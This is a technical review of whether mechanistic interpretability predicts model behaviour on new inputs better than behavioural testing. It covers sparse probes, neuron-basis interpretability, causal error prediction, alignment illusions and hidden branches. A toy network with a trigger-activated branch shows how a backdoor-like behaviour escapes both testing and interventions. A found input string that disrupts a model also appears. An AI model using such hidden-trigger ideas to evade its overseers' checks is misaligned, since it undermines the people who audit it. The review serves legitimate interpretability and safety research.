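*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum post, argues against the fourth premise. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state without going through the steps in between. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in the distant future without simulating every moment until then, so the solar system is reducible in this sense. Ecologists usually have no such shortcut for an ecosystem. The post argues that an advanced AI interacting with its environment will plausibly resemble the ecosystem. If so, the most efficient way to predict what it will do is to run it in that environment, and detailed knowledge of its internals will not help much. Coarse models could still make reliable predictions, but only about a few things.

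A commenter named Erik replied that safety may require only coarse predictions, and that detailed knowledge of a model's internals could support them. For example, someone who roughly understands how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its every move without running it.

The argument from irreducibility relies on an analogy with ecosystems and does not prove that any particular network is irreducible. It also concerns long interactions with an environment, whereas a single pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps. At least some networks allow shortcuts, such as the toy network, where someone who knows that the output copies s can ignore the calculation of c. How many behaviours of large models have such shortcuts is an open empirical question. If a behaviour has none, test results from other conditions will also predict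 it poorly, so the argument favours testing a system where people will use it over both kinds of extrapolation.

### A branch that no test input reaches

A small change to the toy network shows how the third premise can fail without anyone noticing. The network had two hidden units, h₁ = c and h₂ = s, where c is the reviewer's opinion and s records whether the review contains an exclamation mark. Now add a third unit, h₃, which is 1 if the review contains a particular discount code and 0 otherwise. The new output is

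output = sign(h₂ + 2h₃)

where sign gives +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Without the code, the output still copies s. With the code, the sum is either 3 or 1, so the network always classifies the review as favourable.

Suppose no review in the training data or the tests contains the code. A behavioural tester tracking exclamation marks finds that the output matches s every time. A mechanistic researcher sets each unit to zero in turn and finds that only h₂ changes the output, because h₃ is already zero. Both conclude that the output copies s. The network is then used on a website where a fifth of the reviews contain the code, and half of those have no exclamation mark.

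| Reviews on the new website | Share of reviews | Output that both people predict | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 80% | s | s |
| Code and exclamation mark | 10% | +1 | +1 |
| Code but no exclamation mark | 10% | −1 | +1 |

Both people are wrong about the same tenth of the reviews. The researcher's explanation was true of every tested review, and interventions supported it, but it extrapolated no better than the behavioural record.

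Unlike the tester, the researcher could have set h₃ to 1 by hand, which would have exposed the branch even if nobody had thought of discount codes. This is easy with three units, but in a network with a million, a branch that opens only when two units are active together could involve any of about 500 billion pairs. Many of the forced combinations would also never occur with a real input, so a strange result might not matter. Access to the internals makes researchers more likely to find a hidden branch but doesn't guarantee that they will.

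### What sparse probes needed in order to win

None of these objections depends on probes. To get from the extrapolation claim to a prediction about probes, one has to add at least four assumptions:

- SAE latents are the units with which the model itself computes.
- The label matches a concept that the model has.
- A few latents are enough to express that concept.
- Dense probes overfit, or learn accidental patterns that do not hold on the new data.

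If sparse probes fail to win, either the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the result does not show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Smith and colleagues, who ran the tests, wrote that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

Other evidence sometimes narrows down which assumption failed. In the DeepMind test, the dense probe's AUROC on shifted data was 0.999, so the assumption about overfitting was clearly false and a sparse probe could at best have tied. This explains why the sparse probes did not win, but not why they did worse, so at least one other assumption probably failed too. The test on copied activations had already shown that limiting the probes to a few latents could not be the whole explanation.

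The assumption about labels is hard to check because, as Smith and colleagues point out, nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare with an SAE's dictionary. They also doubt that such a list exists.

### Neurons as an alternative to latents

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the assumption that SAE latents are the model's own units, arguing that its neurons already were. A neuron here is a single hidden unit in one of the network's MLP blocks. When active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Researchers had largely given up on explaining networks neuron by neuron because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a well-known example from an image model, the same neuron responded to pictures of cats' faces and car fronts. The usual explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with too few neurons represents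 unrelated concepts with the same ones. SAEs were an attempt to separate those concepts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these estimates are preliminary and depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as a single job.

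Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated responses come from a neuron gradually extending the range of inputs it detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published similar findings from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are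 Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, which removes one reason to prefer latents.

There is also evidence that explanations in terms of neurons will not be short. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. However, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, noted that this test left one group of always-active neurons untouched. With that group included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons rather than 8 per cent.

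inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A single behaviour may depend on far fewer. Still, an account of everything the model does with one token would be enormous, even if every neuron in it were easy to describe.

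How well the descriptions extrapolate is also unsettled. Tigges and colleagues used written descriptions of neurons to predict whether each would be active in a passage, and were right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts the Goodfire results were based on and proposed testing on gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. Such tests matter because the "living room" latent failed in French even though its description also looked accurate on familiar text.

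If neurons turn out to be the model's own units, the failure of SAE probes will be evidence against explanations built from latents but little evidence for or against those built from neurons. Neurons still might not win a probing benchmark. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison was uneven because the neurons had no such training.

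### How far a failure should change a belief

The effect of these assumptions on the strength of the evidence can be calculated, at least with invented numbers. Suppose that sparse probes always win if the extrapolation claim and all four assumptions are true, and otherwise win 20 per cent of the time. If each assumption independently has a 60 per cent chance of being true, all four are true about 13 per cent of the time. The chance of a win if the claim is true is then

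0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 0.2 ≈ 0.3

So sparse probes would win with probability 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. They would fail with probabilities 0.7 and 0.8. For someone who starts out undecided, one failure changes the probability of the claim from 50 per cent to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 47 per cent

A more direct test might have win probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The table compares the two tests, always starting from 50 per cent.

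| Result | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|
| One failure on the weak test | 47% |
| One win on the weak test | 60% |
| Five independent failures on the weak test | 34% |
| One failure on the direct test | 20% |

The probability would fall below 20 per cent only after eleven independent failures on the weak test. Real failures are not independent, because the studies share assumptions, and the two main probing studies also shared a collection of SAEs. If five studies all failed for the same reason, they would count as one failure and leave the probability at 47 per cent.

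A failure counts more heavily against the claim for anyone who confidently expected sparse probes to win. A researcher who gave each assumption a 90 per cent chance beforehand should have put the probability of a win at about 72 per cent if the claim is true. One failure then lowers the probability of the claim from 50 to about 26 per cent. The researcher can reverse part of that drop given independent evidence that an assumption was false, such as the dense probe's near-perfect score, but not by deciding after the failure that the assumptions had never been plausible.

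The probing results much more strongly support two narrower conclusions, that the SAE latents in these studies were worse classifiers than the raw activations for most of the chosen labels, and that detecting harmful requests needs interpretability less than many researchers had thought, as Marks argued. Neither study tested whether someone who knows how Gemma comes to refuse a request could predict its refusals on unfamiliar requests better than someone with only a record of past refusals.

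### The danger of excusing every failure

This defence could shield the extrapolation claim from any contrary result, because a failed test could always be blamed on the latents, the label or the probe. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some targeted test or intervention could in principle prove them wrong. They think many current claims fall short, because intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours at once, has different effects on similar inputs, or works no better than intervening on a quite different feature.

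An imaginary model translates English into Spanish, and in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the translation masculine could be detecting doctors, which would suggest bias, or detecting men, which would not. Both descriptions fit the training data perfectly and differ only on new inputs, such as a man who is not a doctor. A researcher who chooses a description after seeing the result on those inputs will always appear to have been right.

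The first premise of the extrapolation claim can be defended in the same way. Whenever a prediction fails, a defender can say that the researchers had not correctly identified the mechanism. Read that way, the claim is true almost by definition and of little use. The version worth testing is that when researchers can produce and check an explanation, it extrapolates better than behavioural evidence gathered with the same effort.

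An excuse for a negative result is still legitimate if it leads to a prediction that could fail. Smith and colleagues suspected that training on general text was to blame. If so, fine-tuning on conversations should have closed the gap, and it closed about half of it. If the gap comes from the limit on the number of latents, removing that limit should close it, but it did not in Fomin's test on Llama-3.1-8B.

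Lee and colleagues hold that a falsifiable claim about how to fix a model's faults needs a stable causal unit, predictable intervention effects and clear success criteria. A defender of the extrapolation claim must also state, before seeing any new results, which inputs the explanation covers and what output it predicts for each. A rival using only behavioural evidence must make predictions for the same inputs, and the two sets of predictions must sometimes differ, or no result can favour either. The predictions can be about a model's responses to unseen inputs, as in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data? (2025)*, rather than about interventions.

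A fair test is easy to design for the original toy network, without the discount code. It uses 100 reviews in which the exclamation mark and the reviewer's opinion point in opposite directions. Someone who has traced the output to h₂ must predict that the network will misclassify all 100, while someone who knows only that it was right 95 per cent of the time in testing would expect about five mistakes. If the network turns out to have the extra branch, and some of the 100 reviews contain the code, the first person's prediction will be wrong for every favourable review that has the code but no exclamation mark. That counts as a failure of the explanation unless its defender had excluded such reviews in advance.

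## Predicting a model's errors from a known mechanism

Huang and colleagues came close to such a test with a real language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They asked whether a causal account of how the model solves a task helps predict which answers it will get wrong when the inputs change. They predicted only whether an answer would be right, not what the model would say.

The reasoning behind the method is that a model that reliably answers one kind of question presumably has a systematic way of doing so. If the same process produced the answer to a new question, the answer is probably right, whereas a right answer from another process would be partly luck. The method therefore checks on each new input whether the known mechanism still operates. Without this check, the extrapolation claim rests on the assumption that it does.

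### A causal model of the price task

A high-level causal model is a short algorithm whose steps should correspond to steps inside the network. For the price task, with lower limit L, upper limit U and item price X, it is

P = (X > L)

Q = (X < U)

answer = "yes" if P and Q are both true, and "no" otherwise

Huang and colleagues took this algorithm from earlier research on a language model called Alpaca.

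Some of the algorithm's predictions would be hard to get right by accident. Suppose one question has limits of 5 and 10 dollars and an item that costs 3 dollars, so P is false and Q is true. Another has limits of 2 and 4 dollars and an item that costs 7 dollars, so P is true and Q is false. The correct answer to both is "no". But if researchers copy the value of P from the 7-dollar question into the 3-dollar one, both conditions hold there and the answer should become "yes". An intervention that copied only the other question's answer would leave it at "no".

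### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, looks for a set of directions in the activations that carry a variable such as P. The researcher picks a layer and a token, and calls the activations there a_base for the question to be altered and a_src for the question that supplies the new value. The interchange is

a_new = (I − DᵀD) a_base + DᵀD a_src

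The rows of the matrix D are perpendicular unit vectors, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by DᵀD keeps only the part that lies along those directions, and multiplying by I − DᵀD keeps the rest. In two dimensions, let D be the single direction (0.6, 0.8), a_base = (1, 2) and a_src = (3, 1). The base vector's component along D is 2.2, and the source vector's is 2.6. Replacing the base vector's component with the source vector's gives (1.24, 2.32), which still matches the base vector in the perpendicular direction.

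The search learns D from pairs of questions that the model answers correctly. For each pair, the high-level model supplies the answer that should follow the swap, and training adjusts D to make that answer more likely while the network's weights stay fixed. The search therefore favors directions that control the output, whereas an ordinary probe is trained to read a variable. Huang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs per task and tried different layers and tokens. They found P at layers 8 to 10 and Q at layers 11 and 12, both at the whole-number part of the item's price.

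Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the output after the swap matches the high-level model's prediction. If 90 of 100 swaps produce the predicted answer, the accuracy is 0.9.

The price model is not quite complete. Huang and colleagues observed that Llama might answer "no" as soon as P is false, without making the other comparison. In the example above, Llama might then have no value of Q from the 3-dollar question to combine with the new P, and the swap could fail even though the search had found P correctly.

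### Counterfactual simulation

Huang and colleagues' most successful method, counterfactual simulation, is easiest to follow on the indirect object identification task. Given a prompt in which Anna and Ben were working at the school and Ben decided to give a book to someone, the language model must output the name that appears only once, Anna. In the causal model of this task, an intermediate variable records whether the answer is the first or second of the two names. The search located this variable at the second occurrence of the repeated name, in layers 9 to 12.

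Suppose the names are now those of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese, and the model answers with the first poet. The method tests that answer as follows:

1. Collect verified examples, which are familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the prompt about the poets and record its activations where the position variable should be.
3. Insert the part that carries the variable into a verified example, such as the one about Anna and Ben, and leave the rest of that example's activations alone.
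4. See whether the model now outputs the first name, Anna.
5. Repeat with other verified examples and count how often the output follows.

The score is the share of verified examples whose output follows the inserted part. If the model chose the poet by position, the inserted part should carry the value "first" and nearly every verified example should respond to it. If the model guessed or used another cue, the inserted part may carry no clear value and the outputs will vary. Testing many examples matters because the output also depends on the background, meaning everything else in the activations. For the price task, the method checks P and Q separately. When answers are hard to extract from free text, a variant uses the probabilities of the first few output tokens instead.

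Unlike a probe for correctness, this method needs no examples of wrong answers to find the variable or score new inputs. It does require one extra run of the model for every verified example. Value probing, which needs less compute, trains a linear classifier to tell the variable's values apart and treats an uncertain classification as a sign of error. Its AUROCs on the changed inputs varied from 0.61 to 0.87.

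### Five tasks and ten changes

Besides the price and name tasks, Huang and colleagues used three tasks whose mechanisms researchers only partly understand. In the first, the model names the country a city is in. In the second, it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. In the third, it is told to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter and is then asked which book a passage comes from, so an answer counts as correct if it does not reveal the book.

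The team changed each task in two ways without changing its logic. For example, they relabelled the multiple-choice options as "Alfa" through "Delta", or added a fifth option stating that the correct answer was A. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

One baseline was the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its output tokens. The other was a set of probes trained to predict correctness from activations at locations chosen without causal information. A common choice is the last token of the prompt.

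Counterfactual simulation scored highest on 8 of the 10 changes. Huang and colleagues report an average AUROC gain of 13.84 per cent, but do not specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. The best single baseline, confidence in the first output tokens, averaged about 0.72. A gain over that baseline would bring the average to about 0.82 if it is relative, or 0.86 if it is in percentage points. Individual results varied widely. With Chinese names, counterfactual simulation reached 0.997, against 0.767 for the best baseline, while on the reworded Harry Potter question it reached 0.772, against 0.739.

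In another experiment the team varied the strength of a change. The altered city prompts contained two worked examples, both from the same country. The model's accuracy was 89 per cent with examples from Vietnam, a point below normal, and 72 per cent with examples from Suriname. The AUROC of the model's confidence in its first tokens was 0.903 with the Vietnam examples but 0.693 with the Suriname ones. The AUROC of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93, so its advantage appeared mainly when the model was less accurate.

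### The same probe in two places

Counterfactual simulation uses more computation than the baselines, so its wins may be partly due to that rather than to knowing the mechanism. A cleaner comparison is to train the same kind of correctness probe at the last prompt token and at the location of the causal variable. The table gives AUROCs on the changed inputs, with the model's confidence in its first tokens for reference.

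| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Probe at causal location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| Prices: typing errors | 96% → 80% | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| Names: reworded prompt | 98% → 71% | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.665 |
| Cities: prompt in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.910 |
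| Cities: examples from one country | 90% → 78% | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.917 |
| MMLU: option labels | 65% → 60% | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| MMLU: misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.828 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 |

When the names are changed to Chinese, the probe at the causal location scores 0.806 and the probe at the last prompt token scores 0.607, one of the largest differences. The two probes tie exactly on MMLU and nearly tie on the Harry Potter task. For both tasks, the search had placed the causal variable at the last prompt token, so both probes read the same position and the ties are not evidence against the method. The locations differ on six changes, and the probe at the causal location scores higher on all six, by an average of 0.11.

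Choosing a location by its score on familiar data would have missed most of this advantage. Before the shift, the two probes scored the same on prices (0.955) and on cities (0.895), yet the one at the causal location held up better on both afterward. On names, the causal location was already better before the shift (0.914 against 0.822).

This result shows how comparing probes can provide evidence about mechanistic knowledge. The probes use the same classifier and labels but differ in whether interventions guided the choice of inputs. The labels describe the model's performance rather than a property of the text.

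However, the causal location was not always the best place to probe. Huang and colleagues also trained probes on activations that carry only background, and these scored 0.749 on the reworded names prompt, compared with 0.665 for probes at the causal location. Knowing where the variable is does not guarantee that a linear probe there can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Counterfactual simulation also uses more of the causal account than the variable's location.

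### Where knowing the mechanism helped less

The gains shrink when the causal model covers only part of how the model reaches its answer. On unaltered MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for the model's confidence. MMLU's 57 subjects share little except the multiple-choice format, so the causal model describes how Llama selects an option but not how it does the algebra or recalls the law. Llama can make an algebra error and then select the wrong letter through its normal selection process.

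Confidence also predicted errors very well in some cases. Measured on the answer tokens, it scored 0.931 on longer Harry Potter passages, well above the causal probe's 0.828. But it scored 0.491 on the reworded question, no better than guessing, and a user could not have known in advance whether it would work.

All ten changes kept the task's logic intact, and researchers had already proposed a mechanism for every task. The experiment therefore does not cover the harder case where a new input requires a different computation. If the model solved such an input correctly using a different mechanism, counterfactual simulation would wrongly mark the answer as suspect. For prices and names, a few lines of ordinary code can compute the right answer, so these tasks are useful only for testing the method.

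The baselines do not include rewording each question several times to see whether the answer changes, a behavioural method that would use a similar amount of computation. The gains are therefore over one measure of the model's output, not everything a tester could learn from outputs. The evidence on larger models is also limited, because the team tested them only on unaltered city questions and did not run counterfactual simulation on the 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required.

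High interchange intervention accuracy does not always mean good error prediction. AUROC generally rose with that accuracy but stopped improving once the accuracy was near 1. Some early-layer representations controlled the output almost perfectly and still predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly, so a mistake at a later stage does not change them. They suggest choosing between two equally good alignments by how well each predicts errors.

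### Whether an alignment can be an illusion

A more basic worry is that the search might find directions that control the output without being part of the mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how this could happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A network with three hidden units is enough to show it:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

On ordinary inputs the output equals x, and h₃ alone produces it, because h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always 0. An interchange along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, with x = 1 in the base input and x = 5 in the source, adds half the difference between the inputs, or 2, to each of the two units. The hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the source's value. This direction has perfect interchange intervention accuracy, although neither h₁ nor h₂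 contributes to the output on ordinary inputs.

Such an alignment could make counterfactual simulation inaccurate. If a new kind of input disturbed h₁ but not h₃, the network would still give the right output, but the value transplanted along this direction would be wrong, so the method would predict an error.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including three of the researchers behind the error-prediction study, disputed the argument. They showed that explanations most people would accept can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the definition rejects too much. They also argued that Makelov and colleagues found illusions in real models because of how they trained and evaluated the alignments. The disagreement is partly about what it means to find a variable. The direction in the three-unit network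 qualifies if it only has to control the output, but not if the network must also ordinarily use it. Interchange accuracy alone does not show whether the network ordinarily uses a direction.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raised a broader objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Distributed alignment search uses only linear mappings between activations and variables, but the theory behind it allows any mapping, however complicated. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can align any network with any algorithm. In one experiment, such mappings reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on the names task with a randomly initialised language model that could not do the task.

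This result does not directly undermine Huang and colleagues' alignments, because they are linear. But it does mean that the restriction to linear alignments matters a great deal, and they acknowledge that a model may not store every variable linearly. One safeguard, similar to the control tasks used for probes, would be to fit the same alignment to a network with random weights and measure its score.

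Predicting errors on changed inputs is a further check on the alignment, because the search for D does not use those inputs and its training objective does not involve telling right answers from wrong ones. An alignment that only fit accidents of the training pairs would be unlikely to reach 0.997 on Chinese names. The check is much less reassuring for MMLU, where the causal methods had little or no advantage.

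### Circuits that predict how well image classifiers generalise

Two studies of image classifiers used causal structure without first proposing an algorithm. In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) described vision transformers using circuits, which are maps of the connections between a model's components. Each connection has a weight that estimates how much the output would change if an average value replaced the connection's signal.

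Peng and colleagues derived two measures from these maps. Dependency Depth Bias compares a model's reliance on deep layers with its reliance on shallow ones, and is meant for choosing among models before deployment. Circuit Shift Score measures how much a model's circuit on new images differs from its circuit on familiar ones, and is meant for monitoring a model already in use. Neither needs labels for the new images. They report that the two measures tracked performance on new data better than existing measures did, by an average of 13.4 and 34.1 per cent.

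To study the choice among models, *Inside-Out* trained vision transformers with different pretraining and settings on one group of images and tested them on another. The figures below are averages of R² over the paper's individual results. R² is the share of the variation in the models' performance on new images that a linear fit to each measure explains. The confidence method estimates a model's accuracy from the number of new images on which its confidence exceeds a threshold.

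| Images and shift | Accuracy on familiar images | Confidence method | Circuit measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, in a different artistic style | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Tissue slides, from a different hospital | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Wild animals, at a different camera location | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The circuit measure tracked performance better than accuracy on familiar images did in 23 of the 26 combinations of training and test images, though sometimes only slightly. It did worse for models trained on paintings and tested on photographs, with an R² of 0.957 compared with 0.976 for accuracy on familiar images. Computing a circuit took about 13 times as long as running the model.

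Some of the measure's advantage may come from fitting it to the data, since the team designed it after seeing which connections were associated with good performance on these same datasets. They also had to choose where shallow layers end and deep ones begin, and for one variant the average R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.75 depending on that choice.

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each class of object. They scored each model by the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different kinds of image, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on new kinds of image. The best of three measures that compare activations instead of circuits reached 0.58. Banerjee and colleagues argue that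 such measures cannot distinguish two networks that have the same activations but route their computation differently. They also prove that their ranking of models converges on the true one as the number of sampled kinds of image grows, but the proof assumes that models with higher accuracy have higher circuit scores, which they support with experiments rather than derive.

Neither study requires knowing what any component computes. Both are evidence that measurements of causal structure can provide information about generalisation that outputs and activations don't. They are weaker evidence that explanations can do this, since a map of weighted connections isn't a prediction of what a model will do with a particular image.

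### A visual illusion for a language model

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) explained in detail how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, then used that explanation to choose a specific new input. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how long the current line is, how long earlier lines were, and whether the next word fits in the space left.

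A linear probe could predict the number of characters in the current line almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, even though the model stores the counts along a twisting curve in a space of about six dimensions rather than along one direction. Attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, rotate this curve to compare the current count with the line width. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. The team had first tried probing and patching, without much success, and concluded that they had been looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

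Two interventions tested the account. Removing the six-dimensional space hurt predictions of line breaks much more than other predictions. The second intervention used a prompt where the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit within the limit of 50. Replacing the activations for 42 with average activations for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

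The heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break, which marks where the count starts. Gurnee and colleagues found that in records of code changes these heads also attend to the string "@@", a delimiter after which it can make sense to restart the count. This suggested that "@@" might disturb the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning. The researchers inserted it into the prompt about aluminium without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer correctly predicted a new line. The string also distorted the model's answers when asked which of two pieces of text was shorter.

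For comparison, they inserted 180 other two-character sequences at the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these were also associated with code or delimiters, such as ">>" and "}}". Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more, as the explanation implies.

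This prediction about an unusual input succeeded, and it led researchers to a string that few people would have thought to try. However, it covers only one string, tested mostly on one prompt. The 180 sequences show how specific the effect is, but nobody compared the prediction with guesses about which strings would cause trouble from a person who knew only the model's past outputs. A blind search would also have taken little compute, since a standard keyboard can produce only about 9,000 two-character strings. Knowing the mechanism let researchers identify a candidate immediately and explain why it worked.

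The account may also apply only to a limited range of line lengths. Gurnee and colleagues built their dataset from lines of up to 150 characters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) studied another model and found that an idealised spiral fitted its representation of character counts well between 20 and 150 (R² = 0.69), but poorly when the range extended to 300 (R² = 0.18). A spiral fitted on short lines would therefore have been a poor guide to how that model represents long ones.

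## Internal patterns that predict behaviour without causing it

Huang and colleagues used interventions to decide which activations to examine, and got their most robust predictions of errors from features with a distinctive causal role. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues used only observation, predicting which rule each small transformer would follow on new inputs from its attention patterns on familiar ones. When they later intervened on the models, they found that some of the predictive patterns had no effect on the behaviour and others worked against it. An earlier workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), used the same kind of task to dispute the view that only interventions can explain what a model does.

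### Two rules that agree on the training data

The main task is to classify a string of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule adds that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses must never outnumber the opening ones. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are

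counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

The string "())(" is true under the counting rule because it has two opening and two closing brackets, but it is false under the nesting rule because its third symbol has no opening bracket to close.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Yes |
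|)) | False | False | Yes |
|)( | True | False | No |

Half of the training strings nest correctly, and the other half have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Strings like "())(", which have equal numbers but don't nest correctly, never appear. *Patterning* (2026), which reuses the task, points out that a model can therefore reach a perfect training loss by either checking the nesting or comparing the counts. No number of tests on the same two kinds of string would reveal which rule it had learned.

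Li and colleagues tested models on 1,000 new strings that all have equal counts but wrong nesting. They measured accuracy by the nesting rule, so a model's score is the percentage of these strings it rejects.

### What 270 models did with the new strings

The team trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They varied the starting weights, the order of the training data and the weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. The largest had only about 153,000 parameters. All 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out strings of the familiar kind, but their behaviour on the new strings varied widely.

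| Behaviour on the new strings | Models | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all of them, as under the counting rule | 66 | 61 models with one layer, 5 with three |
| Reject at least 90 per cent, close to the nesting rule | 28 | 15 models with two layers, 13 with three |
| Accept only those that begin with "(" | 18 | One |
| Less consistent | 158 | Mostly two or three |

Li and colleagues mapped the models by their answers and saw clusters around the counting rule, the nesting rule and the first-symbol shortcut. They take this as evidence that a model either follows a rule or does not. That conclusion is too strong given the large group of less consistent models, especially for three-layer models, whose behaviour varied enormously.

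The first-symbol shortcut is a real example of a hidden branch, like the discount code in the toy network. It would misclassify half of the false strings in the familiar data, so the 18 models cannot be relying on it there. The team suspects that it is left over from early training, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. All 18 were trained without weight decay, which fits this explanation, since earlier research suggests that weight decay removes unused mechanisms.

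Changing only the random starting weights or the random order of the data sometimes changed a model's accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

### Attention that tracks nesting

An attention head gives each available token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. The models produce their answer at a marker token after the last parenthesis, so the team examined where each head attended from that token. They called a symbol a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones by that point (o(j) < c(j)). A correctly nested string has no violations, and each of the new strings has at least one.

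A head tracks violations on a string if it gives all the violations more attention than any of the other symbols, or gives them all less. Li and colleagues call a head "hierarchical" if it does this on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other symbols.

Almost all hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head attends to violations if the last symbol is a violation, and to non-violations otherwise.

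| String | Opened minus closed, after each symbol | Violation-detecting head attends to | Sign-matching head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | Symbols 3 and 4 | Symbols 3 and 4 |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Symbol 3 | Symbols 1, 2 and 4 |

Sign-matching and violation-detecting heads behave alike on "()))" but in opposite ways on "())(". Every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last symbol never violates the nesting rule, and a sign-matching head attends to every symbol except those that do. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81 per cent had the sign-matching type, 9 per cent had the violation-detecting type and 8 per cent had both.

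### How well the heads predicted the rule

The prediction is that a model with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings will follow the nesting rule on new ones. Li and colleagues tested this on the 180 models with two or three layers, counting a model as following the rule if it rejected more than half of the new strings. Of the models with a hierarchical head, 96 per cent met this standard. The method missed 32 per cent of the models that met it, because they had no such head.

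The standard is lenient, since a model that rejects 51 per cent of the strings hardly follows the nesting rule. Someone could also predict a good deal about a model's behaviour from its training settings, without looking inside it. For example, every two-layer model with the strongest weight decay learned the nesting rule, and every one-layer model with any weight decay followed the counting rule.

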